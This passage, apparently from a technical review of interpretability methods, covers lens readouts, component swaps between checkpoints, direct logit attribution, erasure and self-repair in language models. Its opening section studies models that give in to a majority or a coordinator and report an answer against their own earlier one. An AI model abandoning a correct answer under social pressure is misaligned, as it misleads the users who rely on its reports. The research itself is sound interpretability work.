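| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 0.24 | 0.05 |
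| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.03 | Close to 0 |

The bridge behind the majority's answer was also readable, at 0.40, 0.16 and 0.21 in the first three models. This looks like competition between two lines of reasoning, though Ni and Zou did not check whether both bridges were present in the same case.

A low reading is not evidence that the model has dropped its premise. When Ni and Zou hid the model's earlier answer from the conversation, Llama's reading rose from 0.03 to 0.25. In a separate experiment with multiple-choice questions, a coordinator told the model to report a particular letter regardless of its own answer. A readout at one fixed layer did not rank the model's own letter first in any of 1,000 cases.

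In cases where the model had given in, Ni and Zou then added the J-lens direction of the original bridge to the state, one layer at a time. In Qwen3.5-4B, the original answer became the top prediction 41% of the time, compared with 8% when they added the direction of an unrelated bridge. In Qwen3.6-27B the figures were 19% and 9%, with confidence intervals that meet. Adding the bridge direction had no effect in Gemma or Llama, although adding the direction of the answer itself worked in all four models. Ni and Zou call these results exploratory because they chose the strength of the addition after seeing the outcomes.

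In Qwen3.5-4B, the later layers can still get from "Spain" to "Madrid" if the signal for "Spain" is strong enough. This does not show that they were using the weaker, natural signal when the model answered "Rome". Removing the "Spain" direction would test that. If the logit of "Madrid" fell, the later layers were using the signal, but the majority's answer outweighed it. If nothing changed, the signal was probably readable but unused.

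## Comparing two checkpoints by exchanging their parts

Probes and ablations of a single model often leave doubt about which part of the computation produced an answer. Two checkpoints with the same architecture allow a more direct test. Their layers and readouts have matching dimensions, so an experimenter can build a hybrid from parts of each and see which parts transfer the behaviour. Researchers have exchanged the unembedding matrix, a group of MLPs, and all the layers after a given layer.

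### Swapping the readout

He and colleagues take the last state from training step t, after that checkpoint's own final normalisation, and multiply it by the unembedding matrix from step s:

logits(t, s) = W_U^(s) · h^(t)

If s equals t, this gives the model's normal output. Any other s isolates the term h·Δw of the three-term identity.

The earlier Pythia-1B example, "The keys to the cabinet", is one of 320 prompts used to check whether "are" or "is" had the higher logit. After 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, the model's own readout favoured the correct verb on 80.0% of the prompts. The finished model's readout, applied to the same states, did so on 92.5%.

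This gain is less general than it looks, because every prompt offers the same two verbs. The swap therefore only replaces one direction (the row for "are" minus the row for "is") with another. The gain also disappeared, with accuracy falling to 56.6%, when He and colleagues rotated the finished readout before the swap to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible (orthogonal Procrustes alignment). A rotation preserves how the rows are arranged relative to one another, so the gain came from the rows' orientation relative to the states, not from a better arrangement.

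The plain swap assumes that a direction means the same thing at step 1,000 and at the end of training, and the aligned swap assumes that the rotation that best fits the whole vocabulary is also right for "are" and "is". Either assumption could be wrong, so 12.5 percentage points is a poor estimate of how much the readout had left to learn.

Ordinary next-token prediction gives stronger evidence that the readout lags behind the states early in training. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, using the step-1,000 readout lowered average loss by 1.50 nats for step-256 states and by 0.15 nats for step-512 states. Early states still gave better predictions with a later readout after alignment.

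However, only 2.3% of the predicted tokens were English, whereas about 97% of Pythia's training text is English. On English tokens, the best swaps gained only 0.05 nats at step 256 and 0.06 at step 512. The step-1,000 readout made English predictions from step-256 states worse by 0.73 nats. From step 1,000 onwards, no swap measurably improved English predictions. The lag for English was therefore small and ended within the first 1% of training.

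### When no other readout helps

A swap can also show that a model's errors are not due to its readout alone. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, at step 512, a linear probe on the last state identified whether the subject was singular or plural with 93% accuracy, but the model's own readout chose the right verb 50% of the time, no better than chance. He et al. then replaced that readout with those of other intermediate checkpoints, and the best of them reached 49%.

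The state contained the subject's number, but not along a direction that any of these readouts used to separate "are" from "is". The states probably had to change before the model could express that number. This happened quickly, since the model's own readout had already improved by step 1,000, the next checkpoint in the comparison.

In some constructions, the gap lasts to the end of training. For prompts like "The author that admires the senators", the finished model's readout gave the correct verb the higher logit 75% of the time, compared with 79% for the best readout from another checkpoint and 100% for a probe. The 75% overstates how often the model would produce the correct verb, because it compares only two tokens, and the correct verb was never the top token in the whole vocabulary.

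### Training the readout faster or slower

He and colleagues also trained three small models, each with 31 million parameters, that differed only in the readout's learning rate: a quarter of the normal rate, the normal rate, and four times the normal rate. All three started from the same weights and trained on the same text in the same order.

The readout developed earlier when its learning rate was higher. Its rows can be described as sums of shared directions, each of which grows and shrinks during training. These directions reached their greatest length at a median step of 128 with the slow readout, 64 with the normal one and 32 with the fast one.

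The gap between probe and output also closed sooner. The probe predicted which of four frequency classes the next token belonged to, and its predictions were compared with the model's own. The gap closed by step 2,048 in the slow run and by step 1,024 in the others. In the slow run, applying the step-512 readout to step-256 states lowered the loss by 0.91 nats, and this gain remained after alignment. In the fast run, every state worked best with its own readout.

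This experiment supports the causal claim that a slow readout can delay the expression of information. But changing the learning rate also changes the states, because the layers train against a different readout, so the experiment does not isolate h·Δw as a swap does. Each setting had one run, and the readout made up about 42% of each model's parameters, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B. The fast run's advantage was also temporary. Its loss was 1.20 nats below the normal run's at step 128, but by the end all the runs had losses within 0.06 nats of each other.

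### The convergence gap

Swapping readouts leaves the layers untouched. Zhou (2026), in *The Convergence Gap*, asks at what depth a base model and its instruction-tuned version settle on their predictions. The measure is a KL divergence computed at each layer:

gap_ℓ = KL(p_ℓ ‖ p_L)

Here p_ℓ is the next-token distribution that a lens gives after layer ℓ, and p_L is the model's own final distribution. Suppose the lens gives "Paris" and "Rome" a probability of 0.5 each. If the final probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the gap is 0.51 nats. If they are 0.99 and 0.01, the gap is 1.61 nats, even though the reading at layer ℓ is the same. A model can therefore have a larger gap simply because it ends up more confident.

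Zhou compared six pairs of models, one each from the Llama, Mistral, OLMo, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek families. In each pair, the instruction-tuned model stayed further from its final prediction through much of the later part of the network.

To rule out the effect of confidence, Zhou matched tokens on which the two models had similar final confidence, entropy and lead of the top token over the runner-up. The instruction-tuned models' late gap was still larger, by 0.425 nats with the logit lens and 0.762 nats with the tuned lens. The top token also changed slightly more often in the remaining layers of the instruction-tuned models (0.203 more changes on average), a count that does not use the final distribution.

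The size of the difference depends on the text. Instruction-tuned models, unlike base models, normally receive prompts in a chat template, which marks the turns of a conversation. Zhou ran both models in a pair on the same continuation, which the instruction-tuned model had written. The instruction-tuned model's gap was larger by 1.18 nats with the template and by 0.55 nats without it. When the base model had written the continuation, the difference after endpoint matching was 0.03 nats, with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.23, although the matching was imperfect. The result is therefore much better established for text that instruction-tuned models write.

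### Exchanging the MLPs

A late gap does not show which components cause it, so Zhou exchanged MLPs between the two models while keeping the preceding tokens fixed. Each exchange covered about 40% of the layers. In the 32-layer Llama model, the late group was layers 19 to 31. The table gives the average change in the gap, in nats, over the last fifth of the layers for the five pairs other than DeepSeek, whose MLPs have a different structure.

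| Exchange | Early MLPs | Middle MLPs | Late MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned MLPs into the base model | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.34 |
| Base MLPs into the instruction-tuned model | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.51 |

The late exchange had the largest effect in both directions, and the size of the change alone does not explain this. Because late layers are close to the output, Zhou tested in a follow-up whether any sufficiently large change to them would delay the prediction. Replacing the effect of the late exchange with matched random changes increased the gap by 0.003 nats, compared with 0.327 for the real MLPs.

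A later audit tested the same five pairs with 600 prompts and varied the position and width of the exchanged group. Its results weakened the conclusion. Putting late instruction-tuned MLPs into the base model raised the gap by only 0.070 nats, with a confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.189. The reverse exchange still had a clear effect (−0.625 nats), but so did exchanging a group of MLPs before the late layers (−0.384). Zhou therefore describes the late MLPs as the strongest group tested, without claiming a sharp boundary.

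The measure is also limited because it compares a hybrid's layers only with the hybrid's own final prediction. If the exchange increases a base model's gap, the model settles on its prediction later, as an instruction-tuned model does, but it may predict different tokens.

Zhou checked behaviour only in Gemma, because its gap had responded strongly. Judges preferred the intact instruction-tuned model to the version with the base model's late MLPs in 94.7% of comparisons on assistant-style prompts. Scores on small tests of knowledge and reasoning changed little, so the late MLPs seem to affect the style of Gemma's answers more than their accuracy.

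### Crossing earlier states with late layers

The MLP exchanges do not show whether late layers can produce an effect on their own or need the earlier computation that training changed along with them. *Same Targets, Different Computation*, the study that varied the boundary, addresses this with a four-cell design. Let B be a base model and D a descendant, a model produced by training B further. U is the set of residual states at a boundary, at all token positions, and L is the stack of late layers after it. Zhou runs all four combinations and measures

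Y(U, L) = logit(t⁺) − logit(t⁻)

Both models continue the same prompt, always with their most probable token, until they choose different tokens. The descendant's token is t⁺ and the base model's is t⁻. The readout is the same in all four combinations.

The effect of replacing the base model's late layers with the descendant's can then be measured on either set of states:

Δ_B = Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B)

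Δ_D = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B)

C = Δ_D − Δ_B

Zhou calls C the upstream-dependence interaction. It is near zero if the new late layers work equally well on both models' states, and positive if they work better on the descendant's.

Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the average effect was 0.759 logits on the base model's states and 2.439 on the instruction-tuned model's. The difference between them, the interaction, averaged 1.680 logits and was positive in every pair, from 1.25 in Llama to 2.53 in Mistral. Inserting the new late layers made the instruction-tuned model's token the top prediction in 22.3% of cases on base states and 51.3% of cases on instruction-tuned states.

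The definitions can be rearranged to divide the whole difference between the models:

Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B) = [Y(U_D, L_B) − Y(U_B, L_B)] + Δ_B + C

A residual-state explanation accounts for the bracket, which is the effect of changing only the states, while a late-layer explanation accounts for Δ_B, the effect of changing only the late layers. Neither explanation alone accounts for C, which, like the product term in the three-term identity, appears only when both change.

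Late expression therefore does not show that late layers suffice on their own. Swapping the late layers has an effect of 2.439 logits within the instruction-tuned model, but less than a third of that on the base model's states. A researcher who tested only the instruction-tuned model might conclude that the late layers produce the behaviour.

OpenMath2, a descendant of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics problems, shows the opposite pattern.

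| Comparison | Δ_B | Δ_D | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five instruction-tuned models, average | 0.76 | 2.44 | 1.68 |
| OpenMath2 on mathematics prompts | 3.43 | 3.28 | −0.15 |

OpenMath2's late layers have a larger effect than those of the instruction-tuned models, but they work about as well on states from a model without the mathematics training as on OpenMath2's own states. The base model's earlier layers still have to process the problem and produce a state that the late layers can use.

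On a shared set of 1,400 prompts, Zhou found interactions ranging from −0.54 for OpenMath2 to 2.20 for the final version of Tulu, an instruction-tuned descendant of the same base model. Two other descendants, whose training had simply continued on code or biomedical text, had interactions close to zero. Further training therefore does not always create a dependence on earlier layers. But the released models differ in data, methods and amount of training. The positions where their predictions differ from the base model's also vary from model to model, so the comparison does not hold the tokens constant.

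### Changing only how a response is requested

A controlled experiment in the same paper removes most of these differences. Zhou fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short problems in one of four formats: plain text, JSON, XML or the answer spelled backwards. One version of each model received the format request in ordinary language, and the other received a made-up code, such as "::DAX::", that always stood for the same format. The problems, required responses and training settings were identical, and all the models learned to use the requested format at least 99.8% of the time.

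The table gives the interaction C for each of the three training runs per model.

| Model and run | Ordinary request | Made-up code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, run 1 | 0.83 | 3.88 | 3.05 |
| Qwen, run 2 | 0.37 | 9.87 | 9.50 |
| Qwen, run 3 | 1.58 | 5.71 | 4.13 |
| Llama, run 1 | −4.55 | −2.45 | 2.09 |
| Llama, run 2 | −6.22 | −2.50 | 3.72 |
| Llama, run 3 | −3.82 | 2.91 | 6.73 |

The code raised the interaction in all six runs, by an average of 5.56 logits in Qwen and 4.18 in Llama. Zhou suggests this is because an ordinary request already produces a useful state in the base model, whereas earlier layers have to learn what a new code means. The same outputs can therefore depend on earlier layers to different degrees.

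The evidence for the direction of the change is stronger than the evidence for its size. In two of the three Llama runs, C was still negative with the code, so the new checkpoint's late layers worked better on the base model's states than on the new checkpoint's own states. The choice of comparison token also matters. Zhou first used the base model's prediction under each type of request as t⁻, but the two types gave the same token in only 2 of 468 paired cases. Zhou switched to a token predicted from a neutral prompt before combining the runs.

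The effect on the target token's logit alone was still 4.13 in Llama but fell to 2.15 in Qwen, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 5.05, so more than half of Qwen's effect came from the comparison token's logit.

### Objections to hybrid models

Neither model's late layers were trained to process the other model's states, so a positive interaction could reflect general damage in the hybrids. Suppose Y is 4 in the intact descendant and −2 in the intact base model, and both hybrids are so disrupted that they favour neither token, giving Y = 0. Then Δ_D is 4, Δ_B is 2 and C is 2. The interaction is positive only because the descendant favoured its token by a larger margin than the base model favoured its own.

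Zhou's checks make a complete breakdown unlikely. Patching a model's states back into itself reproduced its logits exactly, which rules out an error in the procedure. OpenMath2 on mathematics and the code and biomedical models had near-zero interactions, so hybrids do not always produce a positive C, although these models' states may also be closer to the base model's. In the experiment with made-up codes, the two versions of each model had weight changes of similar overall size, so the amount of change alone poorly explains the difference between them. These checks do not measure how much damage remains in the hybrids of instruction-tuned models.

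Mismatched coordinates are less of a concern here than in He and colleagues' comparison across early training. Fitting a rotation between the two models' states on half the prompts and testing it on the other half changed the average interaction only from 1.609 to 1.615 logits. This rules out a single overall rotation as the cause of the interaction, but not mismatches that a rotation cannot correct.

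The choice of boundary affects the size of the interaction but not its sign. The choice of tokens also affects its size, and the interaction was 56% as large at randomly chosen later disagreements as at the first one. Shared prompts without a chat template are unnatural for an instruction-tuned model, but the average interaction was similar whether the preceding text came from that model's output (1.51) or the base model's (1.49).

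Both papers have the same sole author and use four of the same model pairs, at the same late layers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### Related tests by other researchers

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, compared two checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on addition problems, one from after supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses) and the other from after all its training. Dalton passed states from the earlier layers of each checkpoint to the later layers of each, giving four combinations, and measured whether a state from a problem with a different carry moved the prediction towards the corresponding digit.

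The design controls for damage better than Zhou's. Dalton subtracted the result of transferring a state for the same problem between the same checkpoints, which cancels any general effect of moving states between them. With the boundary at layer 27 of 32, the different carry moved the prediction by 0.21 to 0.38 nats in all four combinations. The interaction was −0.025 nats, with a confidence interval from −0.084 to 0.030. Each checkpoint's later layers could use the carry in states from the other checkpoint's earlier layers.

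This near-zero result is weak evidence against a general dependence on earlier layers. It comes from 15 pairs of problems. In a separate test on 64 controlled problems, the patch had almost no effect and never produced the predicted answer. Dalton also compared two stages of post-training, whereas Zhou compared base models with their descendants.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied how post-training affects a model's judgement of whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Probes could tell the texts apart in every model, but the models themselves did poorly when asked, and on average post-training made their answers worse. In OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, the decline on summaries of textbook chapters came with supervised fine-tuning. Laubrock joined the first layers of one checkpoint to the remaining layers of the other and traced the decline to weights in the early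 layers.

By contrast, post-training improved several models' judgements about negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Tests on hybrids of the same two models showed that the improvement came from the middle layers.

To check that the hybrids still worked, Laubrock measured their perplexity on ordinary text and tested them on factual statements that both original checkpoints judged alike. These experiments provide independent evidence that a changed answer can depend on weights well before the late layers. They are not a replication, because they did not measure Zhou's interaction.

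Laubrock describes the change as one in how models "read out" what they represent, a phrase that covers everything between the representation of the text and the answer. Some hybrids in the experiments took all their layers from one checkpoint and only the final normalisation and unembedding from the other. In nearly every case, these hybrids ranked the texts almost exactly as the checkpoint that supplied the layers did. The readout in the strict sense, meaning only the final normalisation and unembedding, therefore contributed very little to the change.

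## Why a final-position record cannot name the responsible component

Swapping components between checkpoints can show which ones transfer a behaviour because the experimenter reruns the model after each swap. A final-position record comes from finished runs, so researchers can only analyse the numbers they saved. Saving more measurements rules out more explanations, but even a complete record of the final position usually leaves several components that could be responsible.

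### What each kind of record determines

The smallest useful record contains only the output logits. Researchers can add the top lens words at each layer, then the full residual state after each layer, and finally what each attention block and MLP adds to that state. In the table, each row includes everything in the rows above it.

| Saved at the final position | What it determines | What it leaves open |
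|---|---|---|
| Output logits | Which token ranked first, and by how much | The state that produced the logits, since different states can give the same ones |
| Top lens words at each layer | The layer at which a word enters or leaves the list | The scores of unlisted words, and any information the lens cannot decode |
| Full state after each layer | The net change across each layer, the scale σ, and any lens or probe result | How much of the change came from attention and how much from the MLP |
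| Attention and MLP writes | The direct effect of each block on the logits | What the model would have output if a block had written something else |

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why models sometimes output a word after being told not to use it. In a 28-layer model, the logit lens gave the forbidden word a probability near zero through layer 21, whether or not the model went on to obey. After that, the probability kept rising in the runs that disobeyed, while in the runs that obeyed it peaked around layer 25 and then fell. The curves show that the outcomes separate in the last six layers, but they would look the same whether attention or the MLPs caused the separation. The study uses a separate analysis to address that question.

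### One state, two histories

Saving the full states does not show whether attention or the MLP was responsible. A simplified example tracks only the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" and ignores normalisation. In one run, the attention block of layer 25 adds 3 and the MLP subtracts 1. In another, attention subtracts 1 and the MLP adds 3. If both runs enter the layer with the same state, they also leave it with the same state, because both pairs of writes total 2. Yet attention favours "Paris" in the first run and "Rome" in the second.

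The same weights can produce both runs. Attention reads from other positions, so its write can differ between the runs. An MLP that always writes 2 minus the attention write would then write −1 in the first run and 3 in the second.

Some architectures, such as Pythia's, avoid this ambiguity by running attention and the MLP in parallel, so the MLP's input does not include the attention write from the same layer. Anyone with the saved states and the model's weights can compute the MLP's write and subtract it from the layer's total change to get the attention write. In a sequential model, the MLP's input includes the unknown attention write, and more than one value of that write may fit the saved states, as with the MLP in the example, where every value fits.

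Opposing writes also occur in real models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that MLP writes tend to point against the attention write just before them. They also compared each layer's combined write with the next layer's on about 100,000 tokens, and the cosine averaged about −0.2 in five of seven model families. If two such writes are equally long, the later one cancels a fifth of the earlier one. The net change across a layer can therefore be smaller than the writes that produced it.

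### A jump at layer 20 that depends on layer 5

In the earlier two-coordinate state, the first coordinate is the logit difference and the second does not affect the lens's output. This time, layer 5 writes 1 into the second coordinate, and layer 20 adds four times the second coordinate to the first. No other layer changes either coordinate.

| Run | Lens reading after layer 19 | Final logit difference |
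|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0 | 4 |
| Without layer 5's write | 0 | 0 |
| Without layer 20's write | 0 | 0 |

The lens curve jumps at layer 20, but removing either write eliminates the whole preference. The effects of the two removals add up to 8, twice the preference, so they are not shares of it.

If a second prompt made layer 5 write −1 instead of 1, the two lens curves would first separate at layer 20, although the states would already differ at layer 5. A record of full states would show this earlier difference, but the first difference between states is not a reliable sign of the cause either. Changing a name in a prompt usually changes the final-position state from the first attention block onwards, mostly in ways that may not affect the answer.

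### The first divergence layer

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, used the point where two lens readings separate as a diagnostic. They changed either the characters' names or the number format (for example, from "$5" to "5 dollars") in 677 school mathematics problems. A pair counts as a flip if the model solves the original problem but not the changed version. Flip rates ranged from 28.8% in Qwen2.5-7B to 45.1% in Mistral-7B.

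Han and colleagues define the first divergence layer as the earliest layer at which the lens's top word differs between the two versions. They also patched states from the original run into 60 flipped cases per model. In a separate test, they set the output of one attention block or MLP to zero and checked whether the right answer returned.

| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
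| Average first divergence layer, flipped pairs | 9.1 | 13.0 | 17.2 |
| Average first divergence layer, other pairs | 11.6 | 14.7 | 19.5 |
| Flips that a patch reversed | 3 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Average first layer where zeroing attention restored the answer | 11.8 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| Average first layer where zeroing the MLP restored the answer | 14.9 | 8.0 | 3.9 |

Flipped pairs diverged about two layers earlier than other pairs, but this is a weak signal for any single problem. The AUC, which is the probability that the measure ranks a random flipped pair above a random unflipped one, was between 0.54 and 0.61, where 0.5 is chance.

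The interventions and the lens often pointed to different layers, as the example with layers 5 and 20 would suggest. In Qwen, the top words first differed at layer 17 on average, but zeroing a block could restore the answer as early as layer 4 or 5. The comparison is rough, because Han and colleagues averaged the earliest layer that worked for each problem, and in Llama about five layers worked per problem. Zeroing a block can also restore an answer by luck, because it disturbs the computation. Their formula for the lens also leaves out the final normalisation, which can change which word ranks first.

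The patching results do not follow the order of the divergence layers. Llama's flips were the easiest to reverse, although its first divergence layer lies between those of Mistral and Qwen. Han and colleagues conclude that failures are localised in Llama and spread over many layers in Mistral and Qwen. Qwen's score of zero is surprising because they patched the positions where the two versions diverge. If these are the positions where the tokens differ, patching all of them in an early layer nearly recreates the original problem, which Qwen had solved. Misaligned positions may account for some of the failures, since "$5" and "5 dollars" can have different numbers of tokens.

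### The case for direct logit attribution

A record that includes the writes seems to escape these problems. The final state is a sum, so researchers can calculate how much each term contributed to the logits. This method, direct logit attribution, needs no intervention. For a model with RMSNorm, let d be the unembedding row of the answer minus that of the alternative. The contribution of a write c is

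direct effect = d · (γ ⊙ c) / σ

where γ is the learned gain and σ is the scale of the final state. With σ fixed, the contributions of the embedding and all the writes add up exactly to the logit difference.

The calculation can go further than whole blocks. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, split each attention write by head and by the position the head reads from. Leaving out normalisation, the contribution of position t through one head is

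α_t · d · (W_O v_t)

Here α_t is the attention weight, v_t is the value vector from position t, and W_O is the head's output matrix. They used these contributions to find heads through which a user's instruction outweighs a conflicting system instruction. Calculating the contributions requires the attention weights and value vectors from the whole prompt, which a record of the final position's writes does not contain.

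*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) argues that attribution can be better than patching for finding the heads that resolve a conflict between examples in a prompt. Patching a clean output into an earlier head that encodes the conflict removes the conflict, so the later heads have nothing to resolve. The earlier head then gets a high score even though it doesn't resolve the conflict, which the paper counts as a false positive.

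This is a good reason to prefer attribution for finding which heads write the resolution into the logits. But if the question is what the wrong answer depends on, a head that encodes the conflict is a correct finding. The paper also reports that ablating a separate group of heads lowered the scores of the heads attribution had selected, so those heads' contributions depended partly on other components. Their own attribution scores do not show this dependence.

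### Direct and total effects

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) define the total and direct effects of a write through interventions. The total effect is the change in output when the experimenter replaces the write and lets the model recompute everything that follows. The direct effect is the change when the experimenter replaces the write but holds every other component at its original output. They show that, with σ fixed, direct logit attribution gives the direct effect of removing a write, apart from the sign. Calculating the total effect requires the later components' responses to the replacement, which a record of the original run does not include.

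The earlier examples show that the direct effect can underestimate or overestimate the total effect. The table gives a write's contribution under each measure.

| Write | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 5's write into the invisible coordinate | 0 | 4 |
| Layer 20's write, which converts it into the answer | 4 | 4 |
| Attention write of 3, before an MLP that writes 2 minus the attention write | 3 | 0 |

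In the last row, removing the attention write changes the MLP write from −1 to 2, so the logit difference stays at 2.

McGrath and colleagues compared each layer's direct effect with the total effect of removing it in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They had expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since later layers would also lose part of their input. For most layers and prompts it was smaller, and the two measures correlated poorly except in late layers. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. A ranking by direct effect would therefore have missed the early layers and overstated the importance of many later ones.

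### Erasure in a four-layer model

A component's direct effect can be misleadingly large when later components erase what it wrote to the residual stream. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) reports a clear case in GELU-4L, a language model with four layers numbered from 0. The paper measures how much of the output of head 2 in layer 0 (L0H2) remains in the residual stream.

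L0H2's write remained almost intact until the attention block of layer 2, where six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and removed 90.7% of it in the median case. To test whether these heads were responding to L0H2, Janiak and colleagues removed its write from the input that the heads use to compute their value vectors. After the attention block, 91% of the write remained, compared with 12% in the normal run. Most of the erasure therefore depended on what L0H2 had written.

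Direct logit attribution counts the write and its erasure as separate contributions. For each logit it assigned to L0H2, it assigned about −0.61 to the erasing heads on average, and the two contributions had a correlation of −0.702. The sum over all components is still correct, but a researcher who looks only at the largest positive contribution may pick a write that is mostly erased before the readout.

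Janiak and colleagues then built four prompts for which attribution gives a false impression. One is "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". Attribution indicated that L0H2 helped "bottom" beat "top". When they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its attributed contribution hardly changed. The contributions of four other high-scoring heads changed a lot under the same test.

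L0H2 therefore does not use the sentence about the cupboard to choose "bottom". This test alone does not rule out a constant write that makes "bottom" more likely in every context, but the erasure result suggests that little of the write reaches the readout. The study covers one head in one small model, and its test words were selected because their unembedding rows align with L0H2's write. It proves that attribution can fail in this way, but not how often.

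Patrawala and colleagues provide evidence that partial erasure is common in larger models. When they scaled a layer's write by factors from 0 to 2 before passing it to the next layer, the next layer's opposition to it grew almost linearly with the size of the write. The next layer was therefore responding to the write itself, rather than both layers responding to the same earlier input.

The next layer almost completely reversed some of a write's fifty strongest directions, which together account for at least 15% of its variance, and reinforced others. This opposition was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers and absent in the GPT-2 and Phi models tested. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%. Erasure therefore probably distorts attribution more in some models than in others, and more in some layers of the same model.

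### Self-repair

Removing a component can also change what later components write. McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In one example, when they ablated layer 18, the attention block in layer 20 contributed more to the original answer. Late MLPs that normally reduce the top token's logit also reduced it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

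The responsible component could be either the attention layer that produced the effect in the intact model or the circuit that compensates for that layer's removal, depending on what "responsible" means. The ablated layer contributed in the original run, but the model gave nearly the same output without it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the compensation for individual attention heads on ordinary text:

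self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Such repair has been found in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the ablation made the correct token more likely. Therefore, no fixed correction can convert the direct effects in a record into total effects.

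Some of this repair requires no change in any later block. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, of which a head contributes 0.5. Removing the head's output also shortens the final state, so the normalisation scales up the remaining logits, say by 2%. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that such changes in scale offset around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, but regard the figure as only a rough guide. The effect appears even for heads in the last layer of a parallel model, where only the readout follows.

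They also warn that ablation can produce internal states that no real prompt would produce, so the apparent repair may be weak evidence of how the model normally operates. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) partly addresses this concern. It observed repair in Pythia-410M after reducing the precision of selected heads' weights to 4 bits, which leaves the heads active. The calibration was deliberately poor, so this is still a disturbance, but it is less artificial than setting the heads' output to zero. When the study ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, repair was 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from a broad group of other heads and MLPs.

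*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) instead attributes the apparent repair to opposition that already exists in the intact model and disappears when the opposed write is removed. For example, the MLP that writes 2 minus the attention write opposes that write when it is large, and seems to repair the damage when the write is removed. Erasure and self-repair can therefore be the same dependence under different conditions.

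Even a complete set of single ablations can miss components that matter only as substitutes. GPT-2 Small has eight known backup heads for a task in which three primary heads copy a name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model, which separated the backups from other heads little better than chance (AUC 0.60). After removing the primary heads, it ranked the remaining heads by how much their importance had grown, and the AUC rose to 0.94. A record of the intact run could correctly show small direct effects for the backups without any indication that they can take over the task.

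### What differencing two runs adds

Comparing the records of two similar prompts can remove some misleading contributions. Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, subtracts one run's state from the other's at each layer and multiplies the difference by the unembedding matrix:

difference in lens scores ≈ W_U · (h_ℓ − h'_ℓ)

The same subtraction works for attention and MLP writes. It is approximate because it leaves out the final normalisation. This omission barely affected the top five words in Tuomi's checks, but it makes the sizes of differences hard to compare between layers.

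In Phi-2, an ordinary lens reading at "was" gives generic words such as "not" and "more" for both "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was". Subtracting one reading from the other cancels these shared words. From layer 8 on, the difference shows food words such as "crispy" in one direction, and in later layers it also shows animal-related words in the other.

Subtraction would also help with L0H2 in GELU-4L, because its contribution hardly depends on the text and would largely cancel between two prompts. But a component that the model needs for both prompts would also cancel if it writes the same vector in both runs. For example, the difference would then omit a head that makes any description after "was" possible, even if the model would fail without it.

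What remains after subtraction may not influence the output either. Tuomi built separate directions for edibility, being a pet, and temperature, and measured how far the "hot dog" and "cold dog" states at layer 20 differed along each. He then moved the "cold dog" state towards the "hot dog" state along one or more of these directions and measured what share of the total probability of food and animal continuations went to food.

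| Direction | Difference between the states | Food share after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Edibility | 21 | 0.03 |
| Being a pet | −20 | 0.01 |
| Temperature | 15 | 0.00 |
| Edibility and being a pet together | | 0.98 |

The states differ considerably in temperature, but this difference had no effect on the choice between food and animals. Edibility and being a pet mattered only in combination. The subtraction shows all three differences, but only the intervention shows which ones affect the output. The result comes from one pair of prompts in one model, and the directions partly overlap.

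Tuomi describes the readings as exploratory and chose the published examples from several hundred. In five Pythia models that differed only in their random starting weights, the top ten words for the same contrast had an average overlap of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, but every model still favoured the expected side of each contrast. A difference reading is therefore better evidence that a model distinguishes two prompts than that it represents the distinction with particular words. In the hot dog case, patching suggested that the model works out the meaning at "dog" before attention carries it to "was", so the writes at "was" would not show where the distinction arose.

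### Claims that a final-position record does support

In the 32-layer record, the logit difference rises at layer 25. These lens readings support the claim that the preference becomes readable at the final position between layers 24 and 25. With the full states, researchers can also check how much of the rise comes from a change in σ and whether a probe could decode the answer earlier. If a probe decoded it at layer 20, that would disprove the claim that there was no linearly decodable information about the answer before layer 25.

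If the record includes writes, it supports a statement such as "in this run, the attention write in layer 25 directly raised the logit difference by 1.2, with σ fixed", and it can also rule out a large direct effect for a particular block. These figures help in choosing which components to test first, as long as the list also includes components with small direct effects, such as the early layers in Chinchilla.

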